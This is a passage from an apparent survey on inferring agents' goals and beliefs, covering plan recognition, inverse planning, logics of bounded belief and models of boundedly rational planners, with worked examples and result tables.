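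Comparing the cost of complying with the observations to the cost of *not* complying lets the observer distinguish between goals that the 2009 test cannot tell apart. Ramírez and Geffner imagine an agent on a grid who can move only horizontally and vertically, and whose first move is up. One possible goal is three squares straight above the start, and two others are one square to the left and right of that goal. Moving up first adds no moves to the route to any of them. An agent heading for the left or right goal could also have started by moving sideways without adding moves, but one heading for the goal straight above would have needed two extra moves. With β at 1 and equal priors, the goal straight above gets a probability of 0.47 and the others 0.27 each.

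The formula is approximate because it considers only the optimal plan that includes the observed actions and the optimal plan that does not. If a goal has four equally optimal plans and only one includes the observed actions, the agent should take those actions about a quarter of the time, but the formula gives a probability of one half.

### How often the planner finds the right goal

Ramírez and Geffner tested the 2010 method in six domains, including a hacker attacking servers, a student moving around a campus and a cook preparing a meal. For each problem, they chose a hidden goal, generated a plan for it and gave the recogniser between 10% and 100% of the plan's actions. The following results are for a planner that always finds an optimal plan.

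| Domain | Average number of possible goals | 10% of actions: true goal ranked top | 10%: goals tied for top | 50% of actions: true goal ranked top | 50%: goals tied for top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks into words | 20 | 100% | 6.0 | 100% | 2.2 |
| Carrying keys across a grid | 7.5 | 75% | 1.4 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Attacking servers | 15 | 100% | 1.8 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Delivering packages | 10 | 90% | 2.3 | 100% | 1.2 |
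| Moving around a campus | 2 | 93% | 1.3 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Preparing a meal | 3 | 88% | 1.3 | 100% | 1.3 |

The ties matter, especially in the block-stacking problems, where the true word was always among the top candidates when 10% of the actions were observed, but six words tied for the top on average.

The observer's own planning also has limits. On the block-stacking problems with half the actions visible, a fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found took about 53 seconds, while the optimal planner took more than 23 minutes. But the fast planner ranked the true word first in only 54% of these problems, and it never did so when 10% of the actions were visible. An observer who misjudges the most efficient way to reach a goal will also misjudge what an agent's actions indicate about that goal.

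These results are good evidence that the method can recover goals from the behaviour of agents that plan roughly as it assumes. They are much weaker evidence about people. In four of the domains, the hidden plans were optimal, and in the campus and kitchen problems Ramírez and Geffner generated less efficient ones. The method also assumes that actions have certain effects and that both agent and observer know everything about the starting situation. It tolerates an agent who wastes effort but does not represent one who is mistaken, like Pollack's computer user. (An agent may also take a detour because it could not search far enough to find the shorter route, which the formula treats like any other waste.)

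### Inverse planning as a theory of human observers

People seem to infer goals in a similar way. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) propose that observers do this by inverting their model of how agents plan. In an earlier paper, *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe describe the model as a probabilistic account of how goals produce plans, and test several versions of it in two experiments with human observers.

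The approach represents the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a set of states in which each available action leads to other states with certain probabilities. For each goal, the observer needs the value of every action in every state. She then considers the agent's choices one by one. Suppose someone who may be going to a café or a bank turns left at a corner, which is two steps shorter than turning right for the café and two steps longer for the bank. Under Ramírez and Geffner's formula with β at 1, which favours shorter routes, the probability of this turn is 0.88 if the goal is the café and 0.12 if it is the bank. The person's next turn is one step shorter than the alternative for the café and one step longer for the bank, so its probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Multiplying the probabilities for each goal and applying Bayes' rule with equal priors gives the café a probability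 of 0.95.

Ramírez and Geffner point out two disadvantages of this approach compared with theirs. The observer has to compute and store a value for every combination of goal, state and action, and has to see every one of the agent's actions from the start. However, the approach can represent actions with uncertain results, which their classical planner cannot.

One of the earlier experiments concerned online inference, in which an observer judges the goal while the action is still going on, and another concerned retrospective inference, in which she judges it looking back. The two judgments can differ. If the person walks most of the way to the café and then heads for the bank, an observer could reasonably have thought halfway through that the café was the goal. Looking back, she has to decide whether the bank was the goal all along or the person changed goals. Her answer depends on how persistent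 she thinks people's goals are.

In experiments of this kind, agreement between a model and human judgements is evidence about how people attribute goals. It does not show that people attribute them correctly, since they and the model may make the same mistake. To check whether the attributions are correct, an experimenter has to know the agent's goal independently, as Ramírez and Geffner did in their tests by choosing it themselves.

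### Trying again after an obstacle

Commitment is easiest to see when an attempt fails. After Willie reached for the bottle and missed, it had to keep its persistent goal, whereas an agent with a passing wish could have given up. A persistent goal alone does not guarantee action, but if an agent normally acts on its goals, a second attempt is evidence of commitment.

A man who waved at a cab that drove past may have wanted a ride or only to greet the driver. His next actions show which he wanted and help to distinguish his end from his means.

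| What he does next | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Waves at the next cab | He was not just greeting a particular driver |
| Phones a cab company | He wants a cab, however he gets it |
| Walks to the bus stop | He wants to get somewhere, and the cab was a means |
| Goes back indoors | He believes the trip impossible or pointless, or he was never committed to it |

An observer can learn more when an agent tries a different means than when he repeats the same one. Someone who waves at ten cabs in a row might just like waving. If he tries a cab, a phone call and a bus, the obvious common feature is that each would take him somewhere. This complements the guarantee test, because here the outcome has not occurred and the observer sees whether the agent keeps trying.

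Repeated attempts can quickly distinguish commitment from a passing wish. Suppose a committed person tries again after 90% of failures, someone with a passing wish tries again after 30%, and an observer initially considers the two equally likely. Each new attempt triples the odds of commitment, so its probability rises to 0.75 after one, 0.90 after two and 0.96 after three. This calculation assumes that each new attempt is independent evidence, which would be wrong if, for example, a man waves at every cab out of habit, because his third wave would add little to the evidence from his first.

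A further attempt also tells the observer something about belief. If the man still has the goal, he cannot believe that it is impossible. If the observer knows that the buses are on strike and sees him waiting at the stop, she can infer that he does not know, provided she is right that he is there to catch a bus. (He may be sheltering from the rain, and the same behaviour would then fit a different goal and a different belief.)

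The observer should calculate costs from the agent's beliefs, as Pollack's distinction requires, and obstacles show why. Suppose a woman wants to enter a shop. The front door is two steps away but locked, and the back door is five steps away and open. Walking to the front door first and then round to the back takes nine steps. She walks to the front door.

If an observer knows that the front door is locked and applies Ramírez and Geffner's formula to the actual shop, Δ = 9 − 5 = 4. With β = 1, the woman's walk to the front door then has a probability of only 0.02 if she wants to go in, so the observer may conclude that she wants to read the notice on the door. If the observer instead supposes that she believes both doors are open, Δ = 2 − 5 = −3 and the probability is 0.95. When she tries the handle, finds the door locked and sets off round the building, the observer should change the beliefs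 it attributes to her about the door, but not the goal. If she walks away instead, she may have lost interest in the shop, or she may not know that it has a back door.

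## Agents that do not draw every conclusion from their beliefs

An observer who thinks the woman at the shop knows that the door is locked is wrong about what she believes. An observer can also be right about an agent's beliefs but assume she has drawn conclusions from them that she has not yet drawn. The standard logics of belief build in this second mistake because their agents are logically omniscient, meaning that they believe everything that follows from their beliefs.

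### Where omniscience comes from

Two rules are enough to produce it. One is K, the first rule of KD45. The other, generalisation, turns every provable formula into a belief. Nguyen (2011), in *Reasoning about Resource-bounded Multi-agent Systems*, gives both as part of the smallest modal logic, and both hold whenever belief means truth in every accessible world. Suppose that φ logically implies ψ:

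1. The formula φ → ψ is then provable.
2. By generalisation, the agent believes it, so Bel(φ → ψ).
3. By K, if she believes φ, she believes ψ.

In a logic where agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs, anyone who knows the rules of chess also believes whatever those rules imply about who wins with perfect play, even if the proof would take longer than her lifetime. Alechina and Logan point out in *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents* that this amounts to assuming that deliberation takes no time.

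They also criticise a popular way of making the accessible worlds more concrete, because it can give an agent knowledge that she could not reach by deduction. On this approach, an agent knows whatever is true in every state of the whole system in which her internal state is the same as it is now. Suppose a modeller's system contains only one state in which the traveller is at the third corner on her way to the harbour, and in the next state the captain cancels the ferry. At the corner, she then "knows" that he is about to cancel it, although nobody has told her.

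### The traveller who has not worked it out yet

Suppose that the traveller sets out for the evening ferry with three beliefs:

- *O*: today is 1 October.
- *O* → *W*: if today is 1 October, the winter timetable applies.
- *W* → *N*: if the winter timetable applies, there is no ferry tonight.

She needs two inferences to see that her trip is futile, and each takes her as long as walking to the next corner. At the first corner she concludes *W*, and at the second she concludes *N* and turns back.

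An observer knows that she has these three beliefs and assumes that her beliefs are closed under logical consequence. Realism rules out choosing to catch a ferry that one believes will not run, so he expects her to give up before she leaves the house. When she walks on, he infers that she does not want the ferry and looks for another reason to go to the harbour, such as the fish market. His argument is valid, but its premise that she has already concluded *N* is false.

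The size of the error depends on how common he assumes slow thinking is. Suppose he initially gives the ferry a probability of 0.9 and the fish market 0.1. Someone going to the market would certainly walk on, and he thinks that someone who wanted the ferry would do so only 5% of the time. When she walks on, the probability of the ferry falls to 0.31. If he changes only his planner model, and supposes that half the people who wanted the ferry would still be working it out and would walk on in the meantime, the probability falls only to 0.83.

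At least four explanations fit what he has seen:

| Explanation | What she believes as she walks | What she will probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | She lacks one of the premises, such as today's date | Turn back when she reads the notice at the quay |
| Slow inference | She has the premises but has not reached the conclusion | Turn back on the way, although nothing has happened |
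| A policy of not reconsidering | She has the premises, but does not check her plan against them while she walks | Turn back when she next reviews the plan |
| A different goal | She may have any of these beliefs, including *N* | Go on to the fish market |

If she turns back in an empty street, that is good evidence of slow inference, though a scheduled review of her plan could look the same. The observer will see it only if he keeps watching. He could ask her which timetable applies today, but the question might prompt the inference he is trying to detect. If she stops and says "Oh no", he learns that she had the premises and wanted the ferry, but not how long she would have taken to draw the conclusion without being asked.

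### Explicit belief, deduction and awareness

To describe her correctly, a logic must let her believe the premises without believing the conclusion. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, did this by separating explicit beliefs, which an agent actively holds, from implicit beliefs, which also include everything that follows from the explicit ones. When the traveller leaves the house, she believes *N* implicitly but not explicitly.

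Levesque defines explicit belief using situations, which are like worlds except that a sentence may be both true and false in them, or neither. In a situation where *O* is both true and false, *O* → *W* is also true, since a conditional counts as true when its first part is false, but *W* need not be true. The traveller can therefore explicitly believe *O* and *O* → *W* without explicitly believing *W*.

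This gives the right result for an odd reason, since the traveller does not seriously entertain the idea that today both is and is not 1 October. Her explicit beliefs also remain closed under a weaker logic, so if she believes that today is 1 October, she must explicitly believe that today is 1 October or Kohl is on top of Mount Everest. *Reasoning about Other Agents’ Beliefs under Bounded Resources* (Alechina, Logan and colleagues, 2009) makes this objection to repairs of the possible-worlds approach in general. In the ferry example, the logic also allows her not to have drawn the conclusion but contains nothing that would lead her to draw it two corners later.

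Kurt Konolige's 1984 thesis, *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, models belief without possible worlds. An agent has a base set of sentences and a set of inference rules, which may be incomplete, and it believes whatever it can derive from the base with those rules. If the traveller's rules include modus ponens, which takes her from *O* and *O* → *W* to *W*, she believes *N* as soon as she sets out. Without that rule or an equivalent, she never derives *N* from these premises. No choice of rules describes a traveller who first comes to believe *N* at the second corner, so the model suits a student who has never learned a rule better than a traveller who has not yet applied one.

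Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern took a third approach in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, first presented in 1985. They kept implicit belief as truth in all accessible worlds and added awareness as a filter:

Explicit Bel φ = Implicit Bel φ ∧ Aware φ

Whether the traveller explicitly believes *N* depends on what awareness means. Roughly, Fagin and Halpern's idea is that an agent must be aware of a concept before she can have beliefs about it. This works for William III, who had no concept of nuclear weapons. But the traveller's own premises mention the winter timetable and the ferry, so she has every concept she needs, and the formula makes *N* an explicit belief at once. A modeler can instead let awareness be any list of sentences and leave *N* off it. This gives the right answer only because the modeler already knew it, and Alechina and colleagues complain that the list has no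 connection to the agent's limits of time and memory.

Another of Fagin and Halpern's logics, the logic of local reasoning, may be closer to how people ordinarily miss conclusions. An agent can have several frames of mind and fail to combine what she believes in each. The traveller might know the date from her work and the timetable from her holidays. Her beliefs within each frame are still closed under logical consequence, so the logic can explain why she has not combined the premises, but not why she needs time to draw the conclusion once she has. The journal version of *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988) also adds time, with learning and forgetting among the possible applications.

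However, replacing belief with explicit belief is not enough to let the traveller keep her intention. The three premises are true in every world that she believes possible, so there is no ferry in any of them. By realism, she therefore cannot choose to catch the ferry, even if she has not noticed that there isn't one. To let her keep the goal until the second corner, a modeler must also weaken realism, for example so that it rules out a goal only if she *explicitly* believes it to be false. Her intention then becomes futile when she concludes that there is no ferry. Likewise, she does not foresee a side effect that follows from her beliefs until she has worked it out.

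### Inference that takes time

Step logic, which Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis introduced, gives an agent a separate set of beliefs for each moment, and each application of the inference rules takes one unit of time. For the traveller this gives

- time 0: *O*, *O* → *W*, *W* → *N*
- time 1: the same, and *W*
- time 2: the same, and *N*

This is the first of these logics to have her turn back at the second corner. It also gives the observer a way to rule out slow inference. If she is still walking at time 5, and he is right about her premises and how fast she infers, he needs another explanation. Ho Ngoc Duc's logics guarantee that an agent will eventually come to believe every consequence of her beliefs, but they set no time limit, so an observer who uses them can never rule out slowness just because she is still walking.

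*The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* (2018) describes a way to measure reasoning by effort instead of time. Level 0 contains only what the agent's knowledge base states explicitly, and each level adds conclusions drawn from the level below. If each level allowed one inference like the traveller's, *W* would be at level 1 and *N* at level 2. The hope is that low levels take little computation but are enough for most of the problems that people and robots face. An observer could then assume that someone in a hurry reasons at level 1 and someone studying a timetable at level 3, although the observer would still have to decide how much effort each had made.

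Alechina and Logan consider closure safe for an agent that acts on its beliefs if two conditions hold. The observer must close the beliefs under the rules the agent actually uses, which may be much weaker than classical logic, and he must describe the agent on a timescale that is coarse compared with the time it needs to finish reasoning. If the traveller takes two minutes to infer *N*, the observer can treat her as if she inferred it at once when he checks on her every ten minutes, but not when he watches her at every corner.

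Some agents never finish reasoning because their rules keep generating new conclusions. Alechina and Logan suggest a timeout for these agents. If the observer samples the agent's state every ten minutes, for example, he credits it with whatever its procedure can derive in that time. *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* favours levels over timeouts, on the grounds that levels control the effort of reasoning in a way people can understand and explain.

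Alechina and Logan think it is safest not to assume that an agent's beliefs are closed under any rule of inference, and to treat every inference as an event. The observer must then find out which sentences the agent starts with. If the agent is a machine, the observer can sometimes read them from its memory. For example, if the location that stores a temperature sensor's output contains 20, the observer may say that the machine believes it is 20 degrees outside. A machine with two sensors may have incompatible beliefs, which the logic allows.

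An observer can still predict a good deal about such an agent. Alechina and Logan describe a vacuum-cleaning agent that looks up its beliefs in a list and makes no inferences. It starts in the first of two rooms with a charged battery and the goal of cleaning both. They used automated theorem provers to show that after three runs of its program, the agent is guaranteed to believe that both rooms are clean. The proof uses the agent's program, beliefs and goals, but not the consequences of those beliefs. Nobody can read the traveller's memory like this, so her observer has to guess her premises as well as her speed.

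### Attributing beliefs to someone who forgets

In the logics so far, the traveller keeps every conclusion she draws. Alechina and colleagues gave their agents limited memory as well, and let them reason about one another. Each agent has a store of premises and a working memory that holds a fixed number of formulas. What an agent believes at a given moment is what is in working memory. In one unit of time, it can do one of the following:

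- read a premise from the store into working memory;
- combine two formulas in working memory to derive a new one, by a rule called resolution;
- copy a formula from another agent's working memory, which gives it a belief about what that agent believes;
- erase a formula, or do nothing;
- draw a conclusion about its own beliefs or another agent's.

If working memory is full, a new formula overwrites an old one. Limits also apply to how many formulas an agent may copy and how deeply it may nest beliefs about beliefs.

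Alechina and colleagues do not give their agents rule 5 of KD45, by which an agent that does not believe φ believes that it does not believe φ. With rule 5, an agent that has not yet derived φ could record that it does not believe φ and later derive φ. It would then have contradictory beliefs about itself even if its premises were consistent.

The traveller's friend on the island tries to work out what she is thinking. He believes that she believes *O* and *O* → *W*, and he assumes that she reasons by resolution. The model allows him to conclude that she will believe *W* at the next moment. But he will be wrong if she spends that moment reading in another premise or doing nothing.

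If her memory is unlimited, his mistake might only be temporary. If she eventually makes every available inference and forgets nothing, she will come to believe *W* and keep believing it. If her memory is limited, his mistake can last forever. Suppose her working memory holds two formulas and a new one always overwrites the older of the two. Her store contains the three premises about the ferry and two thoughts about dinner: *V*, that her friend is a vegetarian, and *S*, that the shop on the quay sells wine. The table shows her working memory under two strategies, one in which she thinks about the ferry first and another in which she turns to dinner after each conclusion.

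| Time | Ferry first | Dinner after each conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *O* | *O* |
| 2 | *O*, *O* → *W* | *O*, *O* → *W* |
| 3 | *O* → *W*, *W* | *O* → *W*, *W* |
| 4 | *W*, *W* → *N* | *W*, *V* |
| 5 | *W* → *N*, *N* | *V*, *S* |
| 6 | Gives up the ferry | *S*, *O* |
| 7 | | *O*, *O* → *W* |
| 8 | | *O* → *W*, *W* |

With the first strategy, she reaches *N* at time 5, because she has to read in the premises as well as make two inferences. With the second, her memory at time 8 is the same as it was at time 3, so she keeps repeating the same steps. She believes *W* for two moments in every five and never reaches *N*. A friend who expects her to infer *N* eventually will be wrong however long he waits. She may keep her intention until she gets to the quay, although her store held everything she needed from the beginning to see that it was futile.

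This is why nobody can guarantee correct attribution to such an agent, however long both parties go on reasoning. The friend knows her premises, her rule of inference and the size of her memory, but both columns are compatible with all three.

To remedy this, Alechina and colleagues propose attributing a reasoning strategy to the other agent as well. A strategy can be a set of preferences among formulas, which determine what she thinks about next and what she drops from memory. If the friend knows that she puts the ferry first, he can follow her reasoning line by line and expect her to turn back after time 5. If he knows that her thoughts keep returning to dinner, he won't attribute *N* to her at all. Once he knows the strategy, his attributions are correct in the limit, although he may still be wrong along the way. He also needs enough memory, because each belief he attributes to her takes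 up a place in it.

To apply the result, an observer must know a lot about the agent, including its strategy. Someone who designed the agent or has its program may know this, as Sindlar and colleagues' observer knows the rules of a game character. An observer of a person would have to infer her strategy from her past behaviour, which also depends on her goals. "Belief" also has a narrower meaning in the model than in ordinary use. We would normally say that the traveller still believes it is 1 October while she thinks about wine.

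Kaplan and Schubert (2000) reach a related result with a different method. In their logic, an agent extends her beliefs beyond what she has explicitly learned by a finite computation, and the modeler can choose almost any mechanism for that computation. If the mechanism meets certain constraints, an observer can reason soundly about her beliefs by running it himself. The friend would run a copy of the traveller's mechanism on her premises to find out what she concludes. In practice, people can run only their own minds, so if the friend is quicker than the traveller, he will credit her with conclusions she has not reached.

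### Newer logics, and observers with limits of their own

Recent work has mostly tried to tie these notions to something a program could store. Lorini and Song (2022) start from a belief base, a list of the sentences an agent explicitly believes, and compute her awareness from it instead of stipulating it. Their logic includes explicit belief, implicit belief and awareness, so it can better describe the traveller as she leaves the house. She is aware of the question of whether there is a ferry tonight and implicitly believes that there is not, but does not explicitly believe it. They also show how to represent an agent privately adding a sentence to her belief base.

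*Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) instead limits how many layers of beliefs about beliefs an agent can handle. This limit would not affect the traveller's reasoning, because her premises are about dates and ferries, but it would matter if she had to work out whether her friend thinks that she thinks the ferry is running.

*A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes* (2025) extends the use of belief bases to motivation. Its operators represent what attracts and repels an agent, both with and without regard to her beliefs, and combine to express attitudes such as preference, indifference and ambivalence. This helps an observer describe why the traveller set out. But the framework's belief operator represents implicit belief, so the traveller would count as believing *N* from the start. An observer who used that operator to explain her walk would repeat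 the original mistake unless he looked at the belief base itself.

Observers have limited time and memory too. In *Factive mindreading*, Quillien and Taylor Davies (2026) ask how a well-designed system for reading other minds would work if it had to economize on computation. They offer a model of social prediction, not a logic. They suggest that people's systematic mistakes about one another may come from shortcuts that save computation. Assuming closed beliefs could be one such shortcut. An observer who followed the traveller's thinking from corner to corner would have to keep track of her premises, memory and strategy. It takes much less effort to work out for himself that there is no ferry and suppose that she has done the same.

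## Agents that plan with limited computation

A traveller who is slow to see that there is no ferry has drawn too few conclusions from her beliefs. People can also plan badly when they have all the facts. Someone may know every street in a town but not have worked out the shortest way to the station, because there are too many routes to compare. To infer her goal when she takes a longer route, an observer needs a model of planning that allows for limited computation.

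The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, in which an agent prefers cheaper actions but sometimes takes dearer ones:

P(*a*) ∝ exp(−β · cost(*a*))

Here cost(*a*) is the cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with *a* and makes no mistakes afterwards. β plays the same role as in Ramírez and Geffner's formula, which applies this rule to two options. With β at 1, an agent choosing between two options takes the worse one 12% of the time if its cost is 2 higher, and less than 1% of the time if its cost is 5 higher.

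The Boltzmann model therefore treats every error as random, with worse errors being less likely. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, object that it ignores how hard it is to find a good action. They imagine an agent in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to the orange star when both are easy to find. In another maze, the best route to the orange star is just as long but harder to find, and she goes to the blue star. Each star is as far away as before, so the Boltzmann model makes the same prediction for both mazes. An observer who relies on it may conclude that she now prefers the blue star.

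### A short-sighted agent with two possible goals

In the earlier example with goals A and B, the probability of A was 0.88 with equal priors and β at 1. That calculation assumed the agent knew the true costs, including that the observed route to B costs 9 and the alternative costs 7.

Suppose instead that she looks only one step ahead and guesses the rest from a rough sense of distance. Her guesses about A happen to be right. She overlooks a wall on the way to B, so she estimates the observed route at 7, and she estimates the alternative at 8, which is slightly too high.

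| Goal | Complying seems to cost | Not complying seems to cost | Δ | P(*O* \| *G*) | P(*G* \| *O*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| B | 7 | 8 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.45 |

The formula and the observations are unchanged, but the probability of A is now only 0.55, because an agent heading for B would probably have made the same moves.

An observer could also reach 0.55 by keeping the true costs and lowering β to 0.1. But he would then expect an agent with goal B to take the observed route 45% of the time, and this agent takes it 73% of the time. No positive β can raise his prediction above 50%, because the observed route is in fact the longer one.

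The difference grows if she repeats the mistake. Suppose she wants to reach B and takes the same wrong route on five mornings. An observer who uses the true costs with β at 1 treats these as five separate accidents, and ends up with odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of A. An observer who knows how she estimates distances ends up with odds of about 2.5 to 1. He still wrongly favours A, but he can easily change his mind when he sees her reach the wall and turn towards B.

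### False beliefs and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) had already argued against treating systematic errors as noise. Its example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking perfectly and still be wrong about what they value.

They modelled agents who may have false beliefs and who may discount the future hyperbolically, which means multiplying the value of an outcome after a delay *d* by 1/(1 + *kd*). If *k* is 1 and delays are measured in days, such an agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow. She prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 she takes the $100.

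One of their agents, Alice, sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way, and goes in. In a simplified version, suppose the café is worth 10 to her and is six steps away, a donut is worth 5 and is four steps away, and she discounts each value by dividing it by one plus the number of steps. At the start, she prefers the café, which has a discounted value of 10/7, or about 1.43, compared with 5/5, or 1, for the donut. At the shop door, she prefers the donut, because its value is now 5 and the café, two steps further on, has a value of only 10/3, or about 3.3.

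Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she does not foresee that her preference will reverse. Another agent, Beth, has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she predicts the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. This detour is the better plan for someone who knows she would otherwise give in, but it counts as an error in a Boltzmann model.

Their method infers preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise together. In one test, an agent ate at the donut shop twice and at the café once, taking Beth's detour to get there. The method gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, while a model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts. Of 50 people shown the same three episodes, 54% judged that she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. This result is compatible with an even split, but it is evidence against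 the simple rule that people prefer whatever they choose most often.

Their other experiments give better evidence that people recognise temptation. When 120 participants knew that the agent had accurate beliefs and had seen her choose the café before, they gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Without that background, participants more often suggested a false belief or a simple preference. For example, Beth might have taken the long way round because she wanted noodles and did not know the noodle shop was closed.

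### Following a plan as the agent makes it

These agents still work out the consequences of every action all the way to the end. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modelled the search for a plan itself. In one of their test problems an agent moves through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. They assume that the agent proceeds as follows:

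1. She has one of the possible goals, each with a prior probability.
2. She draws a search budget, which is the number of situations she will examine before acting. Medium budgets are the most likely, since very short plans are unhelpful and very long ones are costly to make.
3. She searches forward from where she is, favouring situations with a low estimated total cost. This estimate adds the cost of getting there to a quick guess at the remaining distance. Her search is noisy, so she sometimes examines a less promising situation.
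4. When she finds the goal or uses up the budget, she adopts the plan that leads to the last situation she selected, which may be only part of the way.
5. She carries out this plan, and searches again when it runs out or when she finds herself in a situation it did not anticipate.

In Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), a method by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After each action, he gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it. He extends a hypothetical plan only when the agent reaches the end of it, so he never has to solve the whole maze for every goal in advance. When a few hypotheses have most of the weight, he replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones. He may also try a discarded goal, or a new plan that starts near the point where an old one went wrong.

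For example, suppose the observer has twenty equally weighted hypotheses about the agent's plan, ten for reaching the blue gem and ten for the yellow one. The agent then uses her only key on a particular door. If eight of the blue-gem plans and two of the yellow-gem plans include that step, the probability that she wants the blue gem rises from 0.5 to about 0.8.

The method can also identify a goal that the agent has made impossible. In one maze, the agent uses her first key to get closer to the blue gem when she should have collected two more keys first, so she can no longer reach it. Ramírez and Geffner's method would rule out the blue gem, because no plan with this step reaches it. SIPS infers that the blue gem is her goal, because an agent who plans only a few steps ahead could easily make this mistake.

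### How well the method worked in 2020

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goal by assuming Boltzmann choices. This method has to estimate the value of situations throughout the problem before it starts. One version sampled situations at random. Another, the oracle, was given the agent's whole path in advance, which no real observer could have, and concentrated on the situations along it. The table gives the share of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first after half the path, and its average computing time per step.

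| Problem | Possible goals | SIPS | Random-sampling baseline | Oracle baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger | 3 | 56%, 2.6 s | 42%, 0.2 s | 44%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 60%, 7.0 s |
| Stacking blocks into words | 5 | 84%, 4.2 s | 49%, 64 s | 80%, 2.1 s |
| Attacking servers | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

SIPS was much faster than the random-sampling baseline on the three larger problems. The accuracy figures are less decisive as evidence against Boltzmann choices because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, the baseline's calculations mostly failed to settle on stable values. Its scores of 33% and 5% are no better than guessing. On the taxi problem, which is small enough for the calculations to finish, the baseline was more accurate than SIPS later on, scoring 92% against 67% after three-quarters of the path.

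SIPS had another advantage, because the inefficient paths in this test came from the same model of planning that it assumed. So Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested it on paths produced in other ways. Given the first three-quarters of paths produced by five people, it ranked the true goal first in 79% of the gem problems and 73% of the word problems. When simulated agents stacked blocks using a much cruder estimate of the remaining distance than SIPS assumed, its accuracy fell from 87% to 43%, though such behaviour is also harder for any method to interpret.

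Eight people also inferred goals from ten paths in the gem maze, six of which were inefficient or failed. The correlation with people's average judgements was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the oracle baseline. On one path, the agent walked towards a door and then turned back for a key she needed. People and SIPS then both gave the blue gem a higher probability of being her goal, but the baseline still favoured the yellow one, because in a Boltzmann model an agent may undo her last few steps by chance.

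### Slips, bad plans and confused goals

Eight people is a very small sample. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports larger experiments and adds two sources of error to the model. An agent may perform an action she did not plan, or temporarily confuse her goal with a similar one. For example, she may mean to spell "pear" but stack the blocks as "paer".

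How long a mistake lasts helps to show what caused it. If someone takes one step out of the house and goes back for her keys, she may have slipped in carrying out her plan. If she gets as far as the bus stop before turning round, she more likely forgot to include the keys in her plan.

The full model's correlation with people's average judgements was 0.87 in the gem maze (18 people) and 0.86 in the word problem (27 people). When an agent used up a key and could no longer reach the red gem, people recognised that she wanted it as soon as she opened the first door. The Boltzmann model's inferences shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one she could still reach without a key. After "paer", the judgements of people and the full model favoured "pear", while those of the Boltzmann model favoured words like "reap", which take fewer moves to reach.

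The Boltzmann model did slightly better than the full model when the only errors in the maze were slips. It also matched people well on planning errors in the word problem, probably because the agent corrected them after one or two moves. Noise therefore adequately describes brief, isolated mistakes, but it fails when one bad decision produces a long series of coherent actions.

People could infer an agent's goal despite a mistake, even without identifying the mistake. They noticed a mistake in 81% of the maze paths and 70% of the word paths that contained one, but correctly identified slips only 20% of the time.

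### Estimating how much an agent computes

SIPS draws every agent's search budgets from one distribution. Jacob and colleagues instead infer a distribution of budgets for each agent or group, along with its rewards. Their method relies on anytime algorithms, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point with a usable one. A search 20 steps deep passes through every shallower depth, so the observer can find out what an agent would do with each budget up to 20 using little more computation than the largest budget requires.

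The two-goal example shows how an observer can learn about goals and budgets together. Suppose he thinks the agent is equally likely to be short-sighted or to know the true costs. If her goal is B, the probability of the observed moves is the average of 0.73 and 0.12, or 0.43. The probability that her goal is A is then 0.67, between the two earlier answers. The probability that she is short-sighted rises from 0.50 to 0.62, and he can use this new estimate the next time he watches her.

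Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. The method recovered these budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model estimated nearly the same β for all five agents, so it did not capture their only difference, which was how far ahead they looked. As in the 2020 tests, the simulated agents behaved exactly as the method assumed.

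The other two tests used records of human play. The second test was a language game in which a speaker sees three colours and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. A speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is a more obvious purple. The budget in this game is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player will interpret a word. The third test was chess, where the budget is the number of positions a player examines.

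| Test | Inferred budgets | Main alternative | No search or extra reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, players grouped by skill | 84.0% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| Colours, rounds grouped by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% | 83.3% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | 44.2% | 43.8% | 42.1% |

The percentages are for identifying the speaker's colour and predicting a chess player's next move. The alternative is a Boltzmann model for colours and, for chess, a model that varies how far players rely on search rather than on their first impression of a move. Inferring budgets hardly improved the predictions, and made them slightly worse when the rounds were grouped by difficulty.

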